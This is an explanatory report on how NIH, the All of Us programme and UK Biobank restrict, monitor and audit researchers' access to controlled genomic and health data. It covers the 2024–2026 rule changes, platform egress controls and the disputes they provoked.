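NIH announced the new terms in July 2024 and brought them into effect on 25 January 2025. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, an approved user must attest that their institution complies with the standard, and any commercial cloud or other outside system the researcher uses must comply too. Repositories must meet a separate standard, NIST SP 800-53, at its moderate level. The terms for users apply whether or not NIH funds the project, according to the University of Michigan's *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*, and they initially covered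 20 repositories.

According to WashU's *NIH GDS Security Standards Update*, on 2 April 2025 NIH began requiring new and renewing users to attest that they met the new standard. Users approved before that date could follow the old rules until their projects ended or came up for renewal.

Under the attestation, an institution can also count as compliant before all the protections are in place. At a minimum, NIH asks it to compare its security with the standard, identify the gaps and write a plan to address them. Accepting a plan may be the only realistic way to introduce a demanding standard at hundreds of universities.

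The standard could still reduce the number of local copies, because a small laboratory may find it easier to use a platform that already complies than to upgrade its own server. NIH would then have moved some researchers to the cloud without banning downloads.

### Keeping data from countries of concern

The second change came on 2 April 2025, when NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in six countries from the agency's controlled-access repositories and the associated data, starting two days later. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban depends on where the institution is located, so it does not apply to a Chinese citizen working at a university in Ohio.

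Within those two days, NIH could stop a researcher in Shanghai from logging in to a cloud platform, but the notice includes no procedure for deleting dbGaP files the researcher had already downloaded.

NIH's bar came alongside a wider rule that the US Department of Justice completed in January 2025 under an executive order of February 2024. The rule took effect on 8 April, four days after the bar. Under its central prohibition, as summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, no US person may knowingly take part in a covered transaction involving data brokerage with a country of concern or a "covered person". Data brokerage broadly means selling or licensing data to someone who did not collect them. The rule protects several kinds of sensitive data in bulk, including genomic data, and sets a threshold for each.

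NIH's bar controls who gets data from its repositories, while the Justice Department's rule restricts what Americans may do with data they already have, including copies downloaded by a company or university.

The reasons for controlling access had changed by this time. The 2007 rules were mainly meant to keep participants' identities private. Falvella writes about foreign adversaries who might use health and genomic data for surveillance, economic gain or military advantage, and who might combine them with location records or smartwatch data. Her figures for the growing danger are less persuasive, because she credits the 300% increase in healthcare data breaches and the 37% rise in ransomware attacks to a 2020 report, and neither figure is about NIH's repositories.

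### New rules for repositories and the people who build them

In a notice of 24 September 2025, NIH (2025) required repositories to standardise how they admit users, accept data and secure their systems. The requirements took effect in stages, the last on 25 February 2026. They cover controlled-access data of any kind, whereas the 2024 update covered only human genomic data. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that does. The notice exempts cloud workspaces that store data only temporarily.

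Cloud platforms also involve people who had little part in the download arrangement. These people, whom NIH calls developers, build and test the software and may need to open real participant-level data to check whether it works. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), released on 24 April, extends the terms for developers to all of NIH's controlled-access repositories, including those that hold non-genomic data.

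A lead developer must apply to a special NIH committee and cannot be a student, trainee or postdoctoral fellow. Approval lasts two years. Developers must notify the committee of a data breach within 24 hours and send a detailed written account within three working days of that notice. To use the data for research, they must apply separately, like everyone else. When the work ends, they must destroy every copy they took from the repository.

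### The draft policy of December 2025

NIH has also proposed a broader policy on which data need controlled access. The draft, which NIH (2025) published in the Federal Register on 18 December, covers genomic data, personal health data, individual clinical trial records and images of the face or head, among others. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement provided for it. Data that researchers had already shared would not have to move to controlled access, though institutions should assess the risk.

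Under the draft, a repository outside NIH's own list would have to review requests in advance, check applicants' identities, restrict sharing with countries of concern and use a recognised security standard. Registration alone would no longer count as controlled access. The draft does not require a repository to keep analysis on its own platform or to check outgoing results, so a repository that sends encrypted files to approved laboratories could still meet the minimum requirements.

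NIH says it wrote the draft partly because of a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. That will be difficult while researchers keep the data on their own institutions' computers.

The draft is less strict about summary statistics than NIH was in 2008, when Homer's test led it to remove allele frequencies from public view. Under the draft, later guidance may state that researchers can typically share genomic summary results without controls.

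It also asks about a service that lets outsiders benefit from individual records without seeing them. Genotyping chips read only some positions in the genome, and imputation fills in the gaps by comparing a person's genotypes with a reference panel of fully sequenced people. Researchers can upload genotypes to TOPMed's imputation server, which returns encrypted results and deletes the data after seven days. The panel stays on the server, although a determined user might still learn something about the people in it by studying the results.

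NIH does not currently let approved users build their own imputation servers from its controlled-access data. It asked whether to allow this if the operators guard against such attacks and meet the security standard for repositories, and if a federal agency funds or runs the server.

Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2026. FASEB, a federation of American biological research societies, asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do to manage controlled-access data (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*). In autumn 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the proposals as under consideration.

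## 2018 to 2026: All of Us opens without offering downloads

All of Us, the biobank that NIH set up, opened its cloud platform, the Researcher Workbench, in 2020 and has never offered researchers another route to participant-level data. It therefore had no earlier copies on university servers to recall, unlike NIH's genomic archives, which had been sending out files for years before they added cloud platforms.

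NIH launched the programme in October 2016 and began enrolling volunteers across the US in 2018, with a target of at least one million. Participants answer surveys, give blood or saliva and urine, and agree to share their electronic health records. The programme aimed to recruit people whom medical research had tended to leave out. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77% of the participants with genomic data came from such groups. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs the programme's Data and Research Center, which holds the data and manages researchers' access.

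### Registering as a researcher

A university researcher who wants to run the earlier blood pressure regression on All of Us data cannot register until her university has signed a Data Use and Registration Agreement. The All of Us Research Program accepts academic and health care institutions, non-profit organisations and government bodies. It does not yet admit companies, although UK Biobank does. The programme's access framework is also meant to cover citizen scientists, but they too would need the backing of an eligible institution.

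The researcher or her university starts the agreement by sending a request with contact details for an official who can sign contracts. Vanderbilt contacts that official, and both sides sign. A university can limit its staff to the less sensitive data or require a separate agreement for each researcher.

After that, she registers online in four steps, for which the programme gives estimated times:

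| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Set up two-step login | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Prove her identity through Login.gov or ID.me | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Complete training in responsible research | 30 to 90 minutes |
| Sign the Data User Code of Conduct | 5 to 10 minutes |

That adds up to between 50 minutes and just over two hours. The All of Us Research Program's *Registration for the Researcher Workbench* lists a state identity card and a Social Security number among the things a US user may need for the identity check. Users abroad can send a photo of a passport. Researchers must renew their access every year, according to a guide from Nova Southeastern University.

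Bick and colleagues put the median time from a researcher's first registration to data access at 29 hours. That is very fast for individual health records, but it leaves out the time her university spent beforehand on the agreement, which could be the slowest part for the first applicant from a small college.

She then creates a workspace and describes her project, and the programme publishes the description in a searchable directory. She adds the data and can start work without first getting a committee to approve the project.

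### The data passport

The programme calls this arrangement a data passport. It approves the researcher, who can then start as many projects as she likes. If the regression makes her curious about kidney disease, she opens a second workspace and writes a second description. With dbGaP, NIH's older archive, she would have to send a new request to a data access committee. UK Biobank also approves each project before releasing data for it.

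AnVIL's passport only lists the approvals that committees have already given. In All of Us, the passport is the approval.

All of Us can do this partly because of how it recruited. The archive in dbGaP combines many studies whose participants agreed to different uses, so a committee has to compare each project with the consent for each study. All of Us participants with genomic data all consented to the same general research use, according to Bick and colleagues, so there is much less to check in advance.

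The programme still checks projects, but mostly after they have begun. Readers of the public directory can request a review, and the programme also audits workspaces routinely. Its Resource Access Board, whose members include participants as well as specialists in ethics, privacy and clinical research, handles the reviews. The board looks for breaches of the code of conduct, including research that might stigmatise a group.

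According to the All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions*, the board can ask researchers to make changes or, if it is very concerned, to pause while it decides. For serious violations, it can recommend that the programme end the project, disable the researcher's account or impose other sanctions. Researchers can appeal.

In terms of the Five Safes, this puts more weight on safe people and less on safe projects. A researcher with a harmful idea may get results before anybody objects, and a dull project description may never attract a complaint. But participants can see what researchers are doing with their data and challenge it. Few are likely to read thousands of descriptions, so the routine audits probably matter more than the public requests.

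The *All of Us Researcher Workbench Account Management Policy* allows only one account per institutional email address, which makes it easier to follow a person's work across projects.

### Three levels of data

The public tier contains only aggregate figures, and anyone can browse it without logging in. The other two tiers contain participant-level data.

The registered tier has survey answers, physical measurements, health records and readings from wearable devices. To make participants harder to recognise, staff shift all of a person's dates back by a random number of days between 1 and 365. They also remove free text, most locations smaller than a state, active military status and diagnosis codes that give a cause of death.

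The controlled tier adds genomic data and more demographic detail. *Characterizing rurality using the All of Us Research Program data* reports that the tier also includes the first three digits of a participant's ZIP code. The programme opened this tier in 2022, two years after the registered tier. Researchers cannot combine the two tiers in one workspace.

The registered tier would supply all the data for the blood pressure regression except the number of copies of the gene variant each participant carries. The researcher therefore needs access to the controlled tier, and so does every colleague she wants to share the workspace with.

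### Working on the platform

She selects her participants with a point-and-click tool and opens the resulting table in a notebook, a web page that holds both her code and its results. She can write in R or Python, or use SAS, a commercial statistics package. For larger jobs, such as a regression on millions of variants, she can rent more powerful machines.

The software runs in Google's cloud region in Iowa. The programme gives each new user $300 in computing credit, and once that runs out, the user needs a Google billing account.

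Researchers may import other data if they have the right to use them and have removed identifying details. They can therefore import data from a university's own study, but not UK Biobank's participant-level data, which they may no longer take off UK Biobank's platform.

The programme supplies the data in numbered versions. In 2026 it offered versions 7, 8 and 9, and it dropped versions 6 and earlier when it moved to a new platform.

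### What may leave

Researchers may download summary statistics, such as the thirty-one numbers from the regression, but they may not download, copy or screenshot participant-level data. The ban applies to every outside destination, so researchers may not ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT to summarise individual records, even if the provider promises not to keep them.

The All of Us Research Program also forbids researchers from publishing any participant count from 1 to 20, or figures from which a reader could work out such a count, though they may report zero. For example, if a paper says that 96% of 300 participants with a certain disease do not smoke, a reader can calculate that 12 do, so the percentage breaks the rule.

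Researchers can avoid this by merging categories or hiding cells. They can also ask the Resource Access Board for an exception, but the programme warns that it will rarely grant one. UK Biobank recommends rounding to a base of at least five, so the All of Us limit is stricter. The programme's rule forbids the number 20 itself, but its advice on downloads treats 20 as acceptable.

No one has to check the counts before publication. Researchers must tell the programme at least two weeks before a paper or talk, but they do not need its approval.

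Trained AI models are a harder case because a model can memorise some of its training records. NIH prohibits researchers from exporting generative models trained on genomic data. All of Us currently goes further and forbids exporting any model trained on participant-level data while officials work out where the limits should be. The programme suggests sharing such models inside the Workbench.

Read literally, that ban would cover the blood pressure regression, since its coefficients are also a model fitted to individual records. The programme clearly does not intend this, because it lets researchers download summary statistics from their analyses. But a statistical model with thousands of coefficients could count as either a banned model or a permitted summary statistic.

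Notebooks often save the first few rows of a table under the code that displayed it. A researcher who posts a notebook to a public code repository could publish those rows by accident, so the programme tells users to clear the results first.

### Alarms instead of an airlock

The Workbench monitors how much data leaves it and raises an alert when the amount is too large. According to the All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy*, the usual cause is an attempted download, deliberate or accidental. An alert shuts down the virtual machine, the rented computer on which the researcher was working. She must then fill in a form stating what she was doing, whether she downloaded anything, and which columns the file contained. If the volume was high, the programme also disables her account automatically, and security staff decide whether to restore it.

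The policy does not specify the size that triggers an alert. Publishing the threshold would help honest researchers plan their work, but it would also let dishonest ones keep each file below it.

Researchers can trigger an alert without trying to download anything. Whatever a notebook displays is sent from Google's machine to the researcher's browser, so a very large table or error message can be mistaken for a file download. The programme advises researchers to print less and split up large jobs.

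A researcher who needs to download a large file of summary statistics can ask for a temporary exemption. According to the All of Us Research Program's *Large Download Requests*, each exemption lasts 48 hours and applies to a named user and workspace. The researcher must summarise the file's contents and confirm that they include no participant-level data. The programme refuses any request to download such data.

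Like cloud download charges, the alerts depend on size, which is a poor guide to sensitivity. A table with ten columns for 747,000 participants, which researchers may not download, takes up about 37 megabytes at five characters a cell. The results of a genome-wide study covering ten million variants, which they may download, take up about 500 megabytes at 50 characters a variant, more than thirteen times as much. Depending on the threshold, an alert could stop the permitted results and miss the forbidden table, particularly if someone took the table out in pieces.

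Besides the alarms, the programme places every workspace that contains its data inside a perimeter, a boundary that restricts where files can go. Verily, the health technology company that supplies the software behind the current Workbench, explains how these boundaries generally work in its *Perimeter policy*. Each customer can adjust the settings, and All of Us does not publish all of its own. The table combines Verily's general description with the programme's rules.

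| Way out | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copying from protected cloud storage straight to a laptop | The perimeter blocks it |
| Copying to a Google storage area outside the perimeter | The perimeter blocks it |
| Moving a file into a notebook and downloading it from there | It may be possible; the platform monitors the volume |
| Uploading from a virtual machine to another company's cloud | It may be possible; the platform monitors the volume |
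| Taking a screenshot of individual records | A rule forbids it |

Verily acknowledges that perimeters "aren't airtight". They are meant to stop someone from taking an entire dataset, but a researcher could still remove small amounts over time.

All of Us therefore blocks some egress from the Workbench and monitors the rest. Its procedures do not include inspecting ordinary results files before they leave. The programme belongs in the middle of the three-point scale, between AnVIL and Genomics England.

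### What the inspector general found

Auditors from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), NIH's parent department, tested the Workbench's controls during a review from November 2023 to June 2025. Their report, *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025), describes the system as it was during a site visit in March 2024.

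When a user tried to download participant-level data, a banner warned that this was prohibited. The user could still download the data by ticking a box below the banner to certify that the download would follow the programme's rules.

The centre at Vanderbilt confirmed that nothing prevented such downloads. It told the auditors that the Workbench could not identify the kind of data in a file, and so could not block only the forbidden kind. This may well be hard to automate, but Genomics England has people inspect the files instead. That would be difficult for All of Us because it has so many users. Even one file a month from each of 25,000 registered researchers would mean 300,000 inspections a year.

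NIH agreed with the recommendation to add a control but defended the existing arrangement. It said that researchers needed to download results to publish them, and that other measures reduced the risk. The programme had considered alternatives and concluded that its approach suited its policies without creating undue barriers to research.

HHS OIG tested whether participant-level data could be downloaded, not whether anyone had taken it, and it reported no theft. All of Us had no authorised copies to recall because it did not offer downloads, but the audit does not rule out unauthorised copies.

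The auditors also found that staff could use the systems from abroad without the required approval. They saw a pop-up warning that they would lose access unless they documented their approval within 24 hours, but they could keep working in the meantime. NIH replied that the centre now blocks all users from countries of concern, in line with NIH's ban of April 2025.

Another finding was that NIH knew of a national security concern but had not told Vanderbilt about it. The department's security office wanted systems with genomic data to count as high risk, which would require more protections. Vanderbilt had classed the system as moderate risk and added some extra controls. It was also giving itself too long to fix weaknesses, with 30 days for critical ones when its agreement with NIH allowed 15.

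An earlier HHS OIG audit of the programme found inadequate protection at Vibrent Health, which ran the technology centre for participants. That finding concerned the systems that served volunteers, not the researchers' platform audited in 2025.

By 17 April 2026, HHS OIG had closed all five recommendations from its 2025 audit as implemented. In the one on downloads, HHS OIG had asked for either a control that prevents them or a "compensating control", which reduces the risk another way. It does not specify which the programme adopted. The current egress policy still relies on alerts, so the closure does not show that downloading participant-level data has become impossible.

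### A new Workbench

The programme replaced the audited platform in 2026. In June 2025, Verily had extended its partnership with Vanderbilt for five years to support the next generation of the Workbench. The new version opened for testing in January 2026, and researchers had until 30 June to move their projects. The programme then shut down the old platform and archived any workspaces that had not been moved, according to the All of Us Research Program's *What to expect during the Researcher Workbench Migration*. In July, the programme was still working out how researchers could recover those workspaces.

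A researcher who had downloaded data would not have faced this deadline. On a platform, the custodian decides when software changes, and a research group that misses the notice can lose access to its work.

The new platform makes its technical restrictions more visible. Before adding data to a workspace, a researcher has to accept the workspace's region, perimeter and limits on who can join. But the All of Us Research Program's *Researcher Workbench* states that the same technical restrictions applied on the old platform and that the program's rules for researchers have not changed. The move alone is therefore weak evidence of tighter control over what leaves the platform.

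### More users and less money

The Workbench has grown quickly. A programme flyer from about 2022 listed more than 2,300 registered researchers at over 350 institutions. Verily (2025) reported more than 17,000 researchers in June 2025. In 2026, NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* reported over 25,000 researchers, 1,500 registered institutions around the world and more than 1,600 peer-reviewed publications. Registration is quick, so the number of researchers actively analysing data may be much lower.

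The dataset has also grown. Bick and colleagues described a release with data from more than 413,000 participants, including 245,388 whole genomes. The 2026 release covers more than 747,000 participants and 535,000 genomes, along with nearly 482,000 health records, according to Becaris Publishing's *NIH Expands All of Us Into World's Largest Integrated Genomic and EHR*. The programme has enrolled more than 888,000 people towards its goal of one million.

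The program's budget, however, has fallen. Friends of All of Us (2026), a group of supporters, puts it at $541 million in fiscal year 2023 and says it had dropped by 72% by 2026, which leaves about $150 million. The group attributes the drop to declining payments from a ten-year fund that Congress created in 2016. For 2027, the group cites a request of $113.8 million, while NIH projects $122 million. Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million in 2026, mostly for studies of particular interest to them.

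NIH says the cuts have reduced enrolment, scaled back data collection and delayed its plans to include more children. It has prioritised security, the stored samples and researchers already using the data. The supporters fear that $113.8 million would pay for little beyond data security and basic maintenance.

The cuts make an airlock harder to afford, since its staff costs would rise with the number of users. They also expose a weakness of offering access only through a platform, because All of Us researchers can use participant-level data only while someone pays to run the Workbench. Researchers with downloaded copies could keep working if a custodian ran short of money.

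## 2019 to 2024: UK Biobank builds its Research Analysis Platform and ends routine downloads

All of Us could build its rules around a platform because nobody yet held copies of its data. But when UK Biobank obtained the money for a platform in 2019, approved researchers had already been downloading its data for seven years, and it let them continue for five more.

### Half a million genomes

In 2018, four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) teamed up to help pay for sequencing the whole genome of every participant. *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (Borfitz, 2024) reports that the project took five years and cost more than £200 million, with the companies paying about half and the government and charities most of the rest. The total comes to roughly £400 per participant.

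The sequences would take up petabytes, and UK Biobank judged it impractical to distribute them. UK Biobank's *Innovative cloud-based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility* (2021) put the whole collection at 11 petabytes and forecast more than 40 by 2025. The forecast proved too high, but the collection had reached about 30 petabytes by mid-2024.

In 2019, the medical research charity Wellcome committed £20 million, about a tenth of what the sequencing cost, to a platform. After a public procurement, UK Biobank gave a six-year contract to DNAnexus, a US company that makes software for analysing genetic data. The data would stay in the UK, on Amazon Web Services (AWS) computers.

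From late 2020, only the four companies could use the platform, and their comments helped to improve it. On 28 September 2021, UK Biobank announced the platform's opening to all approved researchers, although Borfitz dates the launch to January 2022. The first 200,000 genomes were available in November 2021. The full set of genomes followed on 30 November 2023, according to DNAnexus' *Data release versions*.

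UK Biobank's Oversight Committee wrote in 2026 that the original work on the platform had focused on keeping out unapproved users, and that stopping approved researchers from downloading data other than whole genomes had not been a priority. The platform therefore began as a way to handle the size of the genomes, much as NIH's cloud platforms had.

### How a project works

Suppose a researcher wants to run the earlier blood pressure regression on UK Biobank's platform, the UKB-RAP. UK Biobank has approved her application and her university has signed the contract. She opens a platform account and links it to her account in UK Biobank's access system, which lists who may work under each application.

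She then creates a project, the platform's term for a workspace. Each project belongs to one approved application, and she cannot change that later. She ticks the types of data she needs, and the system "dispenses" them into the project. DNAnexus' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the waiting time as 20 minutes to a full day, depending on how much data UK Biobank has approved for her.

The platform fills every project from one master copy of the data and replaces the participants' ID numbers with a set specific to that project. A participant who is 1234567 in one project has a different number in another, so two research groups cannot combine their tables just by matching the numbers. These project-specific numbers also helped UK Biobank trace some of the data that people offered for sale in 2026.

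Large items such as genome files and brain scans arrive as separate files in a folder. The smaller data arrive in a database she can search with SQL, a standard query language. The database has one row per participant and so many columns that DNAnexus splits them across tables of a few hundred columns each. Hospital diagnoses, operations and deaths are in separate tables.

She picks her ten columns and opens them in RStudio, a program for statistical work, or in a notebook. For a genome-wide study she might use Swiss Army Knife, a DNAnexus application that bundles common genetics tools. She can also upload her own software and data. For each job she chooses a machine from a list showing processors, memory and price, and sets a priority based on whether she cares more about speed or cost.

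The charges go to a "wallet", an account that pays for computing and for storing files she creates. If the wallet runs out while those files are still incurring charges, DNAnexus may delete the project. It may also delete a project that contains only the supplied data if nobody has opened it for 60 days. This does little harm, because she can have the data dispensed again.

She can share the project only with people on the same application, one at a time. She cannot copy files into a project that belongs to another application, even if she works on both. When the regression is finished, she downloads the thirty-one numbers. The contract requires her to return her results to UK Biobank, which she can do by sharing the project with a team there.

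### Three years with both systems

For most data, the platform was an additional service, although the 2021 launch announcement described it as a replacement for slow downloads. Researchers could download questionnaire answers, clinic measurements and health outcomes either directly from UK Biobank's old system or from the new platform, so they could use the platform as a more modern download site.

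The Oversight Committee names whole genomes as the data that researchers could never download. But according to DNAnexus, from June 2021 the contract also forbade researchers from taking exome files, which cover the roughly 2% of the genome that codes for proteins, off the platform. DNAnexus warned that its technical restrictions were "not comprehensive" and that researchers had to obey the contract even where the software did not stop them.

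UK Biobank first tried to attract researchers to the platform by including imaging data in the fee for its middle tier of data from 2022, according to its *Transitional Arrangements and FAQs* (2021). AWS had also pledged $1.5 million in credits for early-career researchers and those in poorer countries.

Take-up was respectable, but most researchers kept working as they had before. In mid-2024, UK Biobank estimated that about a third of active projects worked only on the platform. UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements 30 September 2024* counted more than 8,000 platform users among over 19,400 active researchers. By then, UK Biobank had announced the end of routine downloads.

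### The change in 2024

UK Biobank decided in May 2024 that the platform was mature enough for most kinds of analysis and that new projects would have to use it. It called the policy "platform-by-default".

In an interview that Borfitz published in a trade magazine on 12 June, deputy chief executive Mark Effingham said that UK Biobank would soon move to a platform-only model. UK Biobank put the plan into effect with a notice to researchers, which the Oversight Committee dates to 5 July. The annual accounts also put the announcement in July.

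How much warning UK Biobank gave users was later disputed. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical record privacy, alleges that UK Biobank told funders it had ended downloads without notice to users. The group bases this on what it understands UK Biobank to have said in private. If UK Biobank did say so, the June interview contradicts that claim. Early warning matters for security because it gives people time to take a last copy. Many researchers, however, complained that they had received hardly any warning.

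Under the new policy, new projects could get data only on the platform. Researchers with existing projects could keep what they had already downloaded, but they had to use the platform for anything new. UK Biobank said it would not update the data until the last quarter of 2024, so that old and new projects would have the same version while researchers moved to the platform. The pause seems to have lasted longer than planned, because the next release on DNAnexus' list is from 31 March 2025.

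UK Biobank enforced the July notice by marking the supplied data as non-downloadable in every new workspace. Thousands of older workspaces still held unmarked files, and DNAnexus had to write software to go back and mark them. It finished marking them in August 2024. Until the software reached a given workspace, researchers there could presumably still download the tables, although UK Biobank had told them not to.

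Meanwhile, UK Biobank had to prepare tens of thousands of people for software that many had never used. It required everyone to complete training, including a Medical Research Council course on confidentiality, before they could open data on the platform. Wellcome provided another grant, to fund computing credits and a system to check outgoing files automatically.

### What the marking blocked

The marking applied to the files UK Biobank supplied but not to files that researchers made from them, whatever those contained.

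| File | UK Biobank's rule after the change | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|
| A participant's genome, as supplied | It must stay | Blocked the download, as it had since 2021 |
| A supplied file of health data | It must stay | Blocked the download from August 2024 |
| A researcher's new table with one row per participant | It must stay | Allowed the download |
| The coefficients from a regression | It may leave | Allowed the download |

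The third row shows the gap between the rule and the marking. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* forbids researchers from downloading individual-level data, including variables they have created on the platform. If a researcher averages each participant's two blood pressure readings, she can't download the column of averages. But the marking did not apply to that column, because it was in a file she had made.

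A researcher could produce such a file in the course of ordinary work. The smaller data arrive in a database, so she would normally save her ten columns as a new table before running the regression. That table contains 500,000 individual records and has no mark. An honest researcher might have one in every project, and someone who wanted to steal data could make one without defeating any security.

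Someone has to look inside a file to tell whether it holds a result or a copied table. UK Biobank later estimated that, with so many users, checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It chose to develop an automated checker and, until that was ready, relied on the contract, the training and DNAnexus's monitoring.

medConfidential's *Reply to SMC exchange* (2026) argues that UK Biobank had in effect swapped one download service for another. This goes too far. The marking kept the supplied files on the platform, including all the scans, and it ended the routine by which every new project received its own copy. But for tables the criticism is close to the truth.

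UK Biobank told participants that the platform was a bit like a reference library, where researchers come to look things up. Researchers could copy out as much data as they liked, except sequence data, and nobody checked what they took. The UKB-RAP therefore began at the open end of the three-point scale for everything except sequence data. In August 2024 it moved to the middle, where All of Us already was.

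### Why UK Biobank wanted the change

In its notice to researchers, UK Biobank gave three main reasons: the data were growing in size and complexity, researchers everywhere should have equal access to updates, and it needed more secure control over confidential health information.

Genomes and scans are so large that it makes sense to keep them on a platform. Size is hardly a reason to keep the tables there, and tables made up most of what UK Biobank still sent to researchers who weren't interested in imaging. A stronger argument for the platform is that it keeps everyone on the same version of the data.

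Equal access mainly benefits researchers without their own powerful computers. A scientist in a poorer country can rent the same machines as one at Oxford, if she can pay for them, and UK Biobank extended its credits to anyone who needed the support. Researchers whose universities already had large computers viewed the change less favourably, because they could no longer routinely download the data to those computers and had to pay to use the platform instead.

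Control is the strongest reason for moving the tables. In The Transmitter's *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists* (2024), Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, called the transition "painful" but necessary. He also hoped it would help UK Biobank obtain records from family doctors.

UK Biobank had been trying for years to get participants' records from their family doctors. These records cover conditions such as diabetes and depression, which patients often never go to hospital for. Scotland and Wales collect them centrally, but in England thousands of separate practices hold them. In 2024, the health secretary announced that NHS England would take responsibility for supplying the records to studies whose participants had consented. UK Biobank could then apply to one body, which would ask how it protected the data. Moving to the platform was not enough, because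 in 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that the records would not be available on the UKB-RAP until the platform had a system for checking outputs.

Expert opinion in Britain had also moved away from sending out copies. In *Better, Broader, Safer* (2022), a report for the UK government known as the Goldacre Review, Ben Goldacre and Jessica Morley argued that removing names does not make detailed health records safe, and that an organisation has to trust everyone to whom it sends copies. They recommended a small number of trusted research environments (TREs), where researchers would do nearly all their work on NHS patient records and their activity would be logged. Goldacre was not a neutral observer, since he leads the team that developed OpenSAFELY, a platform of this kind, but the argument does not depend on which platform researchers use.

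The review did not oblige UK Biobank to change. It covered NHS records, which hospitals and practices collect while treating people, and it made an exception for patients who had agreed to let their data go elsewhere. UK Biobank's participants had agreed to let researchers around the world use theirs. The July 2024 notice does not mention the review. But UK Biobank depended on the NHS for its hospital records and wanted more, so it had good reason to meet the NHS's expectations.

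### The dispute over "race science"

In October 2024, The Guardian reported that a far-right network, including Emil Kirkegaard and others at the Human Diversity Foundation, claimed to have obtained UK Biobank data. The newspaper had a transcript from an undercover recording. UK Biobank does not allow anyone to use its data for "race science", a common label for attempts to present racial groups as unequal by nature.

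In *A message to our participants* (2024), UK Biobank denied the claim. It said it had never approved any of the people named, and had blocked Kirkegaard's team because it did not regard them as genuine researchers. It also said a specialist firm had searched the internet and the dark web and found nothing of concern. It pointed to technical details in the part of the transcript it had seen, including a file type it does not use, and concluded that the group was most likely discussing summary statistics that anyone can download. It complained that The Guardian would not hand over the full transcript and video.

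These are reasonable grounds for doubting the claim, particularly as UK Biobank said that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have the data while still trying to get them. They do not disprove it, however. UK Biobank could check whether it had approved someone but not whether an approved researcher had passed on a copy, and a web search would not find a file shared privately.

UK Biobank cited the platform as a safeguard and told participants that researchers would "no longer download de-identified data". At the time, thousands of projects still held copies, and researchers could export tables they had made. If UK Biobank was right about the summary statistics, even a stricter platform would not have helped, because platforms are meant to let researchers export such results. The dispute came two months after DNAnexus finished the marking, so it cannot have prompted the change.

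### Imaging researchers object

The most organised opposition came from scientists who study brain scans and other images. More than 100 signed a 12-page statement, which one of them sent to UK Biobank on 11 July 2024. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroimaging researchers pen statement protesting UK Biobank data access changes*, they said their analyses would cost up to ten times as much on the platform as on university computers, and that the platform was "technically too limited" for imaging work. They asked UK Biobank to exempt everyone who used large imaging files until it had dealt with both problems.

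The blood pressure regression uses ten columns and runs once or twice on a small machine. An imaging group may process tens of thousands of scans, find a fault in its method, change a setting and process them all again, paying for each run if it uses a commercial cloud.

The signatories also objected that UK Biobank had not consulted the imaging community beforehand, and said researchers would now hesitate to build long projects on data whose rules could change without warning. Maryann Martone, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought only a crisis could have justified such an abrupt change. Stephanie Noble of Northeastern University had just won approval for a project and spent a month planning her analysis and budget, but she had not yet downloaded any data and had to stop and wait for training.

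UK Biobank replied to the letter within a week. Alan Evans of McGill University, who had signed it, complained that the reply mostly repeated what was on UK Biobank's website. Effingham told The Transmitter that UK Biobank had been talking to imaging researchers since 2021 and that an expert group would go through the letter in detail.

The objectors were right about at least part of the technical problem. The Oversight Committee accepts in its history that in mid-2024 the platform could not support some types of imaging work and other very large computations. It attributes the exemption process to the imaging researchers' complaint about missing tools, although the July notice had already mentioned exemptions for exceptional cases.

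### Who could still download

UK Biobank did not give the imaging researchers the blanket exemption they wanted. Each project had to apply, and the Access Committee considered requests at its quarterly meetings. UK Biobank accepted three grounds:

- the platform lacked the software the project needed;
- it could not supply enough computing power, for example enough graphics processors;
- moving to the platform would add substantial costs, with about £50,000 as a rough guide.

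A lack of research funding did not count. A small laboratory that could not pay an extra bill of £20,000 would therefore not qualify, while a rich one facing £60,000 might. The small laboratory could instead ask for computing credits, which UK Biobank had been giving out in units of £1,000.

UK Biobank also refused exemptions for researchers who wanted to combine its data with another dataset that could not legally enter the platform. If two custodians each require their individual records to stay on their own systems, a researcher can't put the records in one table and has to analyse the datasets separately, then compare the results.

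An applicant for an exemption had to ask for as little data as possible, name everyone who would handle it, show that their institution had a security policy and explain how the finished analysis would get back onto the platform. No exemption covered exome or whole genome data. Each exemption ended when its project did or at the end of 2026, whichever came first.

About 200 institutions had a valid exemption when the Oversight Committee reported in June 2026. UK Biobank had stopped accepting new requests in May 2026, according to its *Applying for a data access exemption*. medConfidential objects that UK Biobank has not published a list of the exempt projects. A list would help participants, who can't otherwise tell which institutions still receive copies of the data.

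Far more copies remained under the old contracts. When the policy changed, around 3,000 projects held downloaded data, and UK Biobank let them keep it until their contracts of up to three years ended, the last by April 2027. The figure of 3,000 does not quite match UK Biobank's count of just over 3,700 projects under way in September 2024. If a third of those worked only on the platform, about 2,500 would have had copies. The counts may use different dates or definitions. There were more copies than projects, because one project could involve several institutions, each with its own contract.

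UK Biobank tried to stop these copies from spreading. A researcher could not reuse a colleague's download for another project, even in the same department, or duplicate a collaborator's files. An institution could not keep a central copy and attach new projects to it.

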